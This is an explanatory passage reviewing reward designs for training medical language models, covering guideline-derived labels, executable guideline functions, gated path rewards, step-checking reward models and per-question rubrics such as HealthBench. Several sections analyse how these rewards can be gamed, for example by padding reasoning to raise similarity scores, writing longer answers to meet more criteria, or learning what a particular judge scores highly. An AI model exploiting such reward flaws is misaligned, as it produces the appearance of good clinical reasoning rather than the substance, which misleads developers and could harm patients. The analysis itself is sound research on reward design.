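Her case leads to the last recommendation, which is the correct option. The wrong options include supportive care alone and continued systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body). Suppose a model in training produces four responses. The first two follow both steps, but the first chooses correctly and the second chooses supportive care alone. The third chooses correctly for the wrong reason, that she is "too old for more treatment". The fourth notices the relapse but overlooks her performance status and chooses continued systemic therapy. The methods differ in which of these responses they reinforce.

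### Labels: the imaging criteria

The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for deciding when to order a scan. Expert panels review the evidence and rate each procedure in each clinical situation as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025) used these ratings as labels in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*. They took 30 of the criteria's 257 topics, which gave about 1,800 combinations of condition, variant and procedure. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 70 percent of these combinations and kept the rest for testing.

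The simplest version of their reward gives a point for the correct rating and another for the required format. On the lung cancer question, a reward of this kind would treat the response that blames the woman's age exactly like the one that follows the tree. Another version also lets the model read abstracts of the studies that the panel cited. Two further versions keep the abstracts and reward reasoning that resembles the panel's written justification, which a language model had first condensed into short statements. In one of them, a small judge model scores the resemblance. The other uses embeddings:

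$$R_{\text{joint}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{label correct}] \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{\text{ref}},\, e_j^{\text{gen}}\right)$$

For each reference statement, the program finds the most similar sentence the model wrote. It averages these similarities, then sets the result to 0 if the rating is wrong.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. The macro average counts the three labels equally, and the weighted average weights them by frequency. The unseen conditions were four topics outside the 30, such as ovarian cancer screening.

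| Version | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Macro F1, unseen conditions | Weighted F1, unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 33.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Label, with abstracts | 45.6% | 56.6% | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Abstracts and judged reasoning | 52.7% | 65.6% | 46.6% | 63.6% |
| Abstracts and joint reward | 51.6% | 65.6% | 44.5% | 63.3% |
| Trained to imitate the labels | 36.7% | 56.2% | 43.3% | 65.1% |
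| Untrained model with 405 billion parameters | 47.0% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 60.0% |

Rewarding the label alone worked badly. The resulting model had a weighted F1 of 37.1%, while always answering "usually not appropriate", which is correct for about 64% of the cases, would score about 50%. Tziakouri and Menolascina report an 18-point gain in macro F1 for the joint reward, but 12 of those points came from supplying the abstracts. The reasoning reward added the other six, which is still a useful gain.

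On the unseen conditions, the two models trained with reasoning rewards had higher macro F1 than the model trained to imitate labels, but slightly lower weighted F1. The much larger untrained model had the highest macro F1. When the system had to find its own studies instead of using the panel's, the joint-reward model's weighted F1 fell from 63.3% to 55.0%. These results suggest that some of the training carries over to other conditions, though four topics are too few to tell how much.

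Extra sentences can never lower the similarity score, because only the best match for each reference statement counts, so a model can raise its score by listing as many considerations as possible. The score may also be high for a sentence that reverses the panel's reasoning in nearly the same words, as with the embeddings that estimated therapeutic alliance. Tziakouri and Menolascina concede that both of their reasoning rewards may overlook logical errors.

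### Programs: MedGuideX

Labels cover only the cases that somebody has already rated. A program can produce the answer to any case that fits its inputs, so Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, converted guidelines into executable functions. The one for the woman with lung cancer might read:

```
if not relapsed:
    return "surveillance"
if performance_status <= 2:
    return "further systemic therapy or a trial"
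return "supportive care; consider one drug or radiotherapy"
```

The team started with 37,970 documents and kept 841 from American sources. A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from them, wrote decision trees for the usable ones and checked the trees against the source. This left 2,793 working functions. The team drew patient details at random and ran the functions on them to produce 4,963 ordinary questions with known answers. A language model also wrote the reasoning behind each answer.

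The model first learned to imitate this reasoning. It was then trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if its answer matched the function's, 0 if it didn't and −1 if the response was badly formatted. This reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a correct answer given for the wrong reason still gets 1.

Shen and colleagues designed a second kind of question to test the reasoning more closely. These counterfactual questions hide one fact about the patient and ask what would happen if another fact changed. In the lung cancer case, the question might hide the performance status, state that the guideline recommended supportive care, and ask what it would have recommended without a relapse. The model has to infer the hidden fact, apply the change and work out the new answer. The reward is 1 only if three conditions hold:

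$$r_{\text{CF}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat{h} = h^{*}]\cdot \mathbb{1}[f(x, \hat{h}) = y]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}' = y'^{*}]$$

Here ĥ is the model's guess at the hidden value h*. The second condition requires that the function f return the original recommendation y when given the known facts x and this guess. The third requires the correct answer y′* after the change.

The final model was trained without this reward because it worked less well. The team compared several combinations of training data, and the best one used both kinds of question for imitation but only ordinary questions for GRPO. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary questions are closer to the benchmarks, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Another possible cause is the reward formula. If the guideline recommends supportive care after a relapse, the hidden performance status could be 3 or 4. A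 program that compares exact values would accept only the one it had drawn, so a model that reasoned perfectly would often get 0.

The finished nine-billion-parameter model did better than its starting point on all four benchmarks. None of them comes from the guidelines used in training.

| Version | Case reports | Medical exam | Abdominal emergencies | Emergency department | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
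| Original model | 32.7% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 25.7% | 53.3% |
| With retrieved guideline text | 31.9% | 74.7% | 82.5% | 27.4% | 54.1% |
| Trained on raw guideline text | 28.9% | 65.0% | 78.4% | 21.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer reward plus a judge of the reasoning | 37.7% | 75.7% | 83.4% | 27.8% | 56.2% |
| MedGuideX | 41.4% | 80.1% | 85.2% | 28.7% | 58.8% |

The best argument for converting the guidelines is that training on the raw text made the model worse. The larger gains, on case reports and the exam, are probably somewhat inflated because Shen and colleagues used those two benchmarks to choose the training combination and the final checkpoint. The gains in their comparison of training combinations match those in the main results. The gains of 3.6 and 3.0 points on the other two benchmarks are cleaner evidence.

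Two physicians also compared MedGuideX's explanations with those of the older GPT-5.0 in 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX in 93 of 160 judgements and GPT-5.0 in 28, and found no difference in the rest. GPT-5.0 still had the higher average accuracy, at 65.3%.

### Paths: GUIDER and the need for a gate

Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER, rewards the steps as well as the answer. Before answering, the policy writes a short list of decision states, such as "relapse after systemic therapy" and "poor performance status". Two sound guidelines can reach the same recommendation by different steps. British and Brazilian guidelines on chest pain, for example, take different routes to the same advice on when to use a blood test for heart damage. A reward that simply compared the list with the path annotated in the training data could therefore penalize sound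 steps.

GUIDER therefore generates several plausible paths for each case and compares the policy's path with all of them. The same model writes these candidates, in a second role called the controller, which learns from the annotated paths. The reward for the policy's path is:

$$R_{\text{proc}}(\hat{z}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, s_m\, J\left(\hat{z}, z^{(m)}\right)$$

The candidate path z⁽ᵐ⁾ gets a score sₘ for how much of the annotated path it covers, and a weight wₘ that is larger for candidates with better coverage. J measures the words that the policy's path ẑ shares with the candidate, divided by all the distinct words in either. The total reward is:

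$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{ans}}\, R_{\text{proc}}$$

R_ans is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.2. Multiplying by R_ans gates the path reward, so a response with a wrong answer gets no path reward.

For the lung cancer patient, the correct path ends at poor performance status, and a model that follows it can still choose supportive care alone. Suppose the path score is 0.8 for following both steps, 0.5 for noticing only the relapse, and 0.3 for blaming her age, and that the imaging study's similarity score has the same values.

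| Response | Answer only (MedGuideX) | Imaging study's joint reward | GUIDER | GUIDER without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps, correct answer | 1 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Both steps, supportive care alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Blames her age, correct answer | 1 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Notices only the relapse, continues systemic therapy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Rewarding a wrong answer with 0.16 can do harm even when a correct one gets 1.06, because GRPO compares responses only within a group, and on a hard question all four may be wrong. If three of them get 0.10 and one gets 0.16, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Training would then reinforce a wrong answer with a convincing path as strongly as if it were the only correct one. With the gate, all four get zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is better.

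The gate does not help when every answer is correct. The path score then determines the whole update, so differences in wording matter as much as correctness does in other cases. The word comparison is also crude because it ignores common words and any word or number of one or two characters. It therefore treats "performance status 3" and "performance status 1" as identical, and does the same with "metastases" and "no metastases". Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that it measures shared words rather than clinical meaning.

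The main test used held-out questions from MedGUIDE, a benchmark built from cancer guidelines. A language model judged how closely each response followed the annotated path.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Weighted accuracy | Adherence to the guideline path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate answers, then reward answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate paths and answers, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
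| GUIDER with one candidate path | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| GUIDER with four candidate paths | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on the annotated paths made the model much better at following them but much worse at answering. GUIDER avoided most of that trade-off, and with four candidates it did best on both measures. Bhatt and Zitnik did not test it without the gate, so the gate's share of the improvement is unknown. The judged-reasoning baseline in *MedGuideX* provides indirect evidence that the gate helps. It started from the same imitation-trained model as MedGuideX and used the same questions and answer reward, but it added a judge's score for agreement with a retrieved guideline without gating it. Its average was 2.6 points lower than MedGuideX's. The missing gate may explain the difference, but an unreliable judge could too.

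The extra candidates also do less to solve the problem of multiple valid paths than the method's description suggests. Each candidate gets credit only for covering the annotated path, so a valid alternative that shares no steps with that path gets no credit. The adherence test also uses the annotated path, so it cannot show whether GUIDER treats other valid paths fairly.

Outside MedGUIDE, the gains were smaller. On RealMedQA, whose questions come from British guidelines, GUIDER raised the average from 1.6 to 1.9 out of 5. A score of 2 means the response is only weakly related to the recommendation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no such training, scored 2.8. On a third benchmark, AMEGA-LLM, GUIDER outscored GPT-5.6-Sol, 22.3 to 19.1 out of 50. Most of GUIDER's large advantage on MedGUIDE therefore seems specific to the kind of guideline it was trained on.

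### Checking steps with another model

Some guideline text is too imprecise to turn into a function or an annotated path, but another model can compare reasoning with it. Yun and colleagues did this with Med-PRM (2025), a reward model that checks each reasoning step against retrieved guideline text. *MedPRMBench* (2026) explains that the released model gives a probability that each step deserves a plus rather than a minus, and a step passes at 0.5 or above. If it worked perfectly on the lung cancer case, it would pass both steps of the response that chose supportive care alone and fail only the conclusion, which would locate the mistake more precisely than a zero for the whole response. The result depends on retrieving the right passage and on how a trained model applies it, whereas a function always returns the same answer for the same patient.

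Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, extended step rewards to psychiatric consultations, where the model must choose its questions before it can diagnose anything. At each turn the system retrieves notes that another language model prepared from textbooks and guidelines, such as a reminder to check how long a symptom has lasted. The policy writes out its reasoning and asks a question. A judge then scores the reasoning on symptoms, alternative diagnoses and the choice of question, and also scores empathy and naturalness. The process score for the turn is the average of these five scores, each taken as a fraction of its maximum. Over a consultation of T turns, the total reward is:

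$$R = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \beta\, \mathbb{1}[\text{diagnosis correct}]$$

The turn reward rₜ adds rewards for good retrieval and new information to the process score, and subtracts penalties for faults such as repeated questions. The process reward is not conditional on a correct diagnosis, so a consultation can collect it for up to ten turns and still reach the wrong one. How much that matters depends on the weights α and β.

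The cases came from 1,000 psychiatric records in four categories: depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, and other disorders. With simulated patients whose answers varied in style and clarity, the trained eight-billion-parameter model diagnosed 62.5% correctly. The same base model trained only by imitation reached 44.0%, and removing the reward for reasoning from the full system lowered accuracy to 58.7%. This is the most direct evidence in the group that step rewards help, although the effect is only a fifth of the total gain. (Li and colleagues report 71.5% with a more predictable simulator, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the results they print for each diagnosis, which imply about 80%.)

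The simulator probably makes all these figures too high. When the model asks about something missing from the record, the simulator infers the patient's answer partly from the correct diagnosis, so questions drawn from the diagnostic criteria tend to get textbook answers, which real patients often don't give. In a small human evaluation, four medically trained graduate students rated the system's professional reliability at 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for DeepSeek-V3, but those consultations also used simulated patients.

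### Judgement that does not survive conversion

Some advice in guidelines cannot be written as a checkable condition, and conversion tends to remove it. Shen and colleagues discarded 827 of their 4,750 candidate recommendations (17%) that had no concrete action or could not be written as a rule. Another 996 failed during conversion to decision trees. The imaging study excluded situations on which the expert panel had not reached consensus. These exclusions make the rewards more reliable but give the model no practice on the questions that experts find hardest.

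Some answers call for clinical judgement that the score doesn't measure. The correct answer for the woman with lung cancer includes "consideration of" chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Her doctor would have to decide whether a single drug is worth its side effects when her liver is failing and she can barely leave her bed. All the methods give full credit for choosing the option that mentions considering treatment, regardless of how well the model considers it.

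Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* that the standard staging systems for liver cancer are too coarse for individual patients, partly because they give too little weight to other illnesses and borderline liver function. Their model reads the whole medical record, and its reward checks intermediate findings such as performance status, liver function grade and invasion of blood vessels. The reward therefore covers more of what a specialist would consider, but only the items the team listed.

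Liver specialists who did not know which model they were reading rated the trained model's reasoning above that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The largest difference was in completeness, which they scored with an eight-item checklist that, as Cui and colleagues point out, closely matches what the reward checked. The higher completeness score shows that training taught the model to report those findings, but it gives little evidence about whether the model reports findings that neither the checklist nor the reward covers.

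### Conflicting and outdated guidelines

When guidelines disagree, as they do on screening for depression, the reward has to follow one of them. Shen and colleagues used only American guidelines because recommendations vary between countries. This makes the reward consistent, but a British patient could get American advice without being told that local doctors would recommend something else. Generating several paths, as GUIDER does, helps when guidelines reach the same answer by different steps, but when they disagree on the answer, the gate gives zero to any response that follows a guideline the reward doesn't use.

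Cui and colleagues compared their model's advice with two liver cancer staging systems, the international BCLC and the Chinese CNLC. In what they call hypothetical analyses of past patients, median survival was 29 months under BCLC, 32 under CNLC and 51 under the model's recommendations. Nobody assigned these patients to follow a particular source of advice, so the 51 months may partly reflect which patients were fit enough for the treatments the model recommended. Still, if either staging system is wrong for some patients, rewarding a model for agreeing with it will teach the model the same mistake.

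Guideline revisions are a problem for GUIDER and MedGuideX because both answer without consulting a guideline. Training has built the old recommendation into the model, and it stays there after the professional body withdraws it. Programs make this fairly easy to fix, because a developer can change one function, generate new questions and retrain the model. Annotated paths would need new annotation. Cui and colleagues propose describing the change in the model's instructions instead, which takes less work than retraining. That may work for a small update, such as adding a drug. A reversed recommendation would be harder to handle this way, since the new instruction would have to override an answer that training had reinforced many times.

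### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines deal with one disease at a time, and their recommendations can become unreasonable when combined. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. To follow them all, she would have had to take 12 medications, costing $406 a month, and follow complicated instructions on matters such as diet and exercise. Treatments for one disease could also worsen another. For example, anti-inflammatory drugs for arthritis can raise blood pressure.

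A collection of separate functions would reproduce this regimen. Each function in MedGuideX represents one recommendation and uses only the patient details that the recommendation mentions. For this woman, the osteoporosis function would return its drug and the diabetes function would return another. A model would earn a point for each correct answer, but no function would account for the number of tablets or which problems she most wants treated. Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors to follow guidelines could create perverse incentives in the care of patients like her. A training reward creates the same incentive more directly, because training adjusts the model towards whatever earns points.

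The best defense of these projects is that a model may learn a general way of reasoning and apply it to complicated patients. MedGuideX improved on real hospital records, which are messier than its training questions. However, three of its four benchmarks require only a diagnosis, so they do not test whether the model can reconcile two treatments, and the abdominal cases have just four possible diagnoses. GUIDER's results outside its own benchmark measure agreement with a reference recommendation, which leaves the same question open.

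A more suitable test would combine recommendations that are each correct alone but unsafe or burdensome together, and ask clinicians to judge the whole plan. Developers could also train on such cases by running several functions on one patient and penalising known interactions between their outputs. This would catch a dangerous pair of drugs, but deciding which of 12 reasonable drugs a tired 79-year-old should stop taking would still depend on her priorities, which a function can use only if someone has asked her about them.

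## Rubrics written for each question: HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

A guideline function uses only the facts that its recommendation mentions, and the CTRS applies the same 11 items to every session. The alternative is to write a rubric for each conversation that lists what a good reply should contain. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote a rubric for each of 5,000 conversations about health. In Rubrics as Rewards, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, then had language models write similar rubrics and used them as a reward. Such a rubric can fit its case more closely than a fixed scale, but its reliability and validity are hard to test because it applies to only one conversation.

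### How HealthBench marks a reply

Every HealthBench conversation ends with a user message, and the model writes the next reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later benchmark. Each criterion can add up to 10 points to a reply's score, or subtract points if it describes a fault, according to TechRound. The judge decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. Chen and colleagues call such criteria atomic, in contrast to graded items like those of the CTRS.

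Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C, and a physician lists three criteria:

- **+5:** tells the parent to have the baby examined urgently
- **+3:** asks whether the baby is feeding
- **−4:** recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age

A reply that says to go to hospital now and give ibuprofen on the way meets the first and third criteria. HealthBench adds up the points and divides by the positive points available:

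$$h = \frac{5 - 4}{5 + 3} = 0.125$$

A reply that only asks about feeding scores 3/8, or 0.375, even though it never advises taking the baby to a doctor. Raising the first criterion to 10 points would reverse the ranking. The weights therefore matter as much as the criteria, and the physician has to choose them without seeing the replies to be ranked.

OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a judge, but a limited one because physicians themselves disagree. The agreement also concerns only whether a reply meets a given criterion, and another physician might have written different criteria. OpenAI partly addressed this with HealthBench Consensus, a subset of 3,671 conversations.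 According to AiNews, it keeps a criterion only if most of the physicians who reviewed it thought it appropriate.

### Later benchmarks and scores in late 2026

HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on it, from OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and then dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points out of 100. A ceiling on scores doesn't explain the small spread, since *InclusionMed* had a separate rule for benchmarks where scores had reached the top and applied it to three others. The models may all miss the same criteria, or the judge may grade the remaining criteria inconsistently. A developer would want to train on criteria that all the models miss and avoid those that the judge grades inconsistently.

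In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, which is a stronger check than agreement on the marking alone. About a third of the 525 cases come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

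Longer answers can satisfy more criteria, so HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A 5,000-character answer loses about 8.8 points.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports launch scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 on its own, and 43.7 for replies written by physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the benchmark and supplied the judge, GPT-5.4, which may have favoured its own answers. However, OpenAI chose cases that were difficult for its own models, which would tend to lower their scores.

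Scores have since risen. *InclusionMed* ran 22 models on HealthBench Professional with the same judge and divided the cases into five kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4 on each kind and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol at least 62.1, so both must exceed 61 overall. Leading models still get different scores on the benchmark, as Qwen3.8 Max scored no higher than 50.8 in any medical specialty.

Among the ten best models in the group's overall ranking, psychiatry had the lowest median score of the six named specialties, at 49.4. Scores ranged from 23.0 for Qwen3.8 Max to 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the low scores may be due to blocked answers rather than bad advice, because the group counted an answer as a failure if the provider's safety filter still blocked it after ten retries. Questions about suicide or drugs seem especially likely to trigger such filters. Psychiatry also had at most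 64 cases, so a few blocked answers could lower its score noticeably.

*ClinConsensus* follows the same approach for medical practice in China. Its 2,500 cases have 30 criteria each, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of them. This threshold makes sense in an examination, but it would be unhelpful as a reward early in training, since a weak model that went from meeting two criteria to meeting nine would still get zero.

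### How Rubrics as Rewards writes its criteria

Physicians cannot write rubrics for every training question, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write them for about 20,000 medical questions. The prompt gave GPT-4o each question with a reference answer from the source dataset and required 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o wrote 7.5 on average and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The reference answers stand in for expert judgement, but according to the paper they came from experts or stronger language models, so some rubrics may contain no direct input from a clinician.

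One printed question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 mEq, a unit for the amount of a dissolved salt. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote a rubric that made both the formula and the 150 mEq dose essential criteria. An answer that argued for a different dose would fail the dose criterion even if the argument was good, so any mistake in the reference answer carries over into the rubric.

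Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning the list into a reward. In the explicit method, the judge scores each criterion separately, giving 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted average of these scores, calculated the same way as a reward built from a clinical scale. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the implicit method, the judge sees the whole list and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1.

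Under the instructions to GPT-4o, missing an essential criterion makes an answer invalid, but the weighted average doesn't enforce this. The seven weights for the bicarbonate question add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer meets only two criteria, applying the formula and using the patient's data correctly, and then recommends giving all 780 mEq at once. It still scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. TherapyGym's reward allowed the same kind of trade-off between skill and safety. A judge that gives one overall rating could treat the dose as overriding the rest of the answer, but it might not.

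### Two ways to count a fault

In the explicit method, unlike in HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues reword a pitfall as something to avoid, so an answer earns credit for not making the mistake. The pitfall's weight also counts toward the maximum score. With the weights from the feverish baby example, the reply that recommends hospital and ibuprofen earns 5 of 12 points, or 0.417.

| Reply | Net points | HealthBench's division | Credit for avoided faults |
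|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, with ibuprofen | 1 | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| Only asks about feeding | 3 | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Hospital, and asks about feeding | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Only recommends ibuprofen | −4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The second column of scores looks more generous, but the order is the same. If P is the total of the positive weights and N the total size of the penalties, the two scores are related by

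$$s = \frac{P h + N}{P + N}$$

For any one question this relationship is linear, so the choice of formula doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The first four replies in the table get advantages of −0.65, 0, −0.97 and 1.62 with either formula.

The choice matters once the developer does something else with the score:

- **Cutting off negative scores.** If a program raises every negative HealthBench score to zero, recommending ibuprofen and declining to answer become equally good. When every reply in a group is that bad, the model learns nothing about avoiding the fault. Crediting avoided faults keeps the two apart.
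- **Adding another penalty.** A fixed penalty of 0.1 for length is worth 0.8 rubric points when the program divides by 8, but 1.2 points when it divides by 12. The second formula would therefore push the model harder towards short answers.
- **Leaving out the standard deviation.** Some versions of GRPO do not divide by it. Crediting avoided faults then shrinks the updates for questions with many listed faults, by a third in this example.
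- **Comparing questions.** A developer who keeps only training answers that score above 0.3 would accept the refusal under the second formula and reject it under the first.

Changing the relative weights has a more direct effect because it can change which answer scores highest. In the lists that GPT-4o wrote, a pitfall subtracts 1 or 2 points and an essential criterion adds 5. In training, a pitfall has a weight of 0.9 and an essential criterion 1.0, so they count almost equally.

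### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with the implicit method scored up to 31% higher than one trained on direct ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. This is a relative gain on a low score. For example, if the model trained on direct ratings had scored 25%, a 31% gain would raise that to about 33%.

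The same GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. In the psychiatric intake project, the measured improvement was 39% smaller with a second judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a model trained with science rubrics on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions whose scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. It improved by 7% over direct rating. Rubrics therefore probably teach a model more than how to score well with its judge, although this result is little evidence about medical advice.

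Criteria written for each question did better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as giving correct information and being concise. This supports the central idea, though four general criteria are a poor substitute for a clinical instrument.

To find out where the gain comes from, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
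|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Compared with direct rating, showing the judge a good reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, almost exactly as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Giving it a rubric written with the reference answer raised the score by 12.0 points. Good reference answers alone therefore provide much of the improvement.

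### Physicians' criteria and machine-written ones

The machine-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, even though the test used criteria physicians had written for the same benchmark. The machine-written rubrics' 1.1-point lead is probably noise, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in another. Physicians also contributed to the machine-written rubrics, because they had approved the reference answers. The result suggests that a physician can write one good answer and leave the rubric to a model, which would save a lot of time.

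Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, though their data support a weaker claim. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, against 32.4% for those it wrote without them. But GPT-4o's rubrics, written without reference answers, reached 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. Even rubrics from Qwen's seven-billion-parameter model led to 31.9%. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics seems to make up for much of the missing expert input, at least on HealthBench.

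The labels and pitfalls did not measurably improve the score. The full rubrics gave 37.2%, rubrics without pitfalls also gave 37.2%, and rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the additional criteria did help. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting the mistakes that matter. The wording may be another reason. They say they phrase pitfalls positively, but the one printed for the bicarbonate question reads "Does not mention the risks", followed by the risks of rapid correction. A judge told to rate how well an answer satisfies the list could therefore reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

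That is worrying for clinical use, where the faults are often the most important items on the list. HealthBench may also test for faults poorly if its score depends mostly on what answers include.

### Whether a small judge is enough

A rubric should make judging easier, since checking for a stated fact takes less expertise than assessing an answer from scratch. To test this, Rubrics as Rewards took about 3,000 physician-approved answers and had o3 write a worse version of each. Rubrics helped judge models of every size pick the better answer, and helped small models most. The test is somewhat circular if some rubrics were based on the same approved answers the judge was supposed to prefer, which seems likely. However, rubrics written without reference answers also beat direct rating, which is better evidence because it avoids this circularity.

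The team then used different judges in training, with machine-written medical rubrics.

| Judge | Trained with direct rating | Trained with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points, but the next smallest gained only 0.1, so the gain did not vary steadily with size. The rubric still brought the weakest judge up to the level of the others. With GPT-4o-mini, the relative gain here was about 10%, well below the headline figure of 31%.

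### An expert rubric for search queries

Medical benchmarks can't show whether higher rubric scores benefit patients, but a program can check the outcome of a search. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. The team works at the investment company Vanguard and presented the study at a workshop of ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance, but the study does not test financial expertise. Its questions come from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset.

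Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into one rubric for all questions, with four criteria scored from 0 to 2: keeping the original meaning (weight 0.35), keeping the important names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge model applied the rubric, and the reward mixed its score with a graded measure of what the search found:

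$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The best result on the main measure came with a = 0.85, so the rubric made up just 15% of the reward.

| Reward | Answer among the first three passages | GRPO groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% | – |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search result | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search result and rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

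With a hit-or-miss reward, nearly all groups of eight rewrites tied, so the model learned nothing from them. The graded search score removed most of the ties but did no better than using the original question. Adding the rubric gained 2.1 points. Since the graded score already separated the rewrites, the rubric helped mainly by indicating which differences between them mattered.

Bansal and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 6%, which is the 6-percentage-point gap between the rubric and the hit-or-miss reward. That comparison is unfair because only training with graded rewards replaced tied groups with new ones. The 2.1-point difference is more trustworthy, although it comes from single training runs.

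Another of their tests suggests that models learned something general from the rubric. Models were trained to get the answer into the first ten passages and then tested on the first three. The model trained without the rubric scored 3.0 points lower than one trained for three passages, while those trained with it scored at most 0.4 points lower. Two judges that were not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher when the model had been trained with the rubric.

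The study offers weaker evidence that its judge agrees with experts. Bansal and colleagues say they checked the judge against the experts' grades before training, but they don't report the level of agreement. They also took the examples in the judge's instructions from the same 100 graded pairs, which would make agreement look better than it is on new questions.

Using the same rubric for every question worked here, but Gunjal and colleagues' fixed list failed in medicine. This is probably because a good search query needs much the same qualities on any topic, whereas a good answer about a feverish baby has little in common with one about bicarbonate.

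### What a validated instrument still offers

Criteria written for each question can cover problems that fixed scales omit. The CTRS has no item on suicide, so TherapyGym needed separate safety flags, while a physician who reads a worrying message can add a criterion about it. The physician still has to foresee the problem, because a response earns no points for handling something that no criterion covers.

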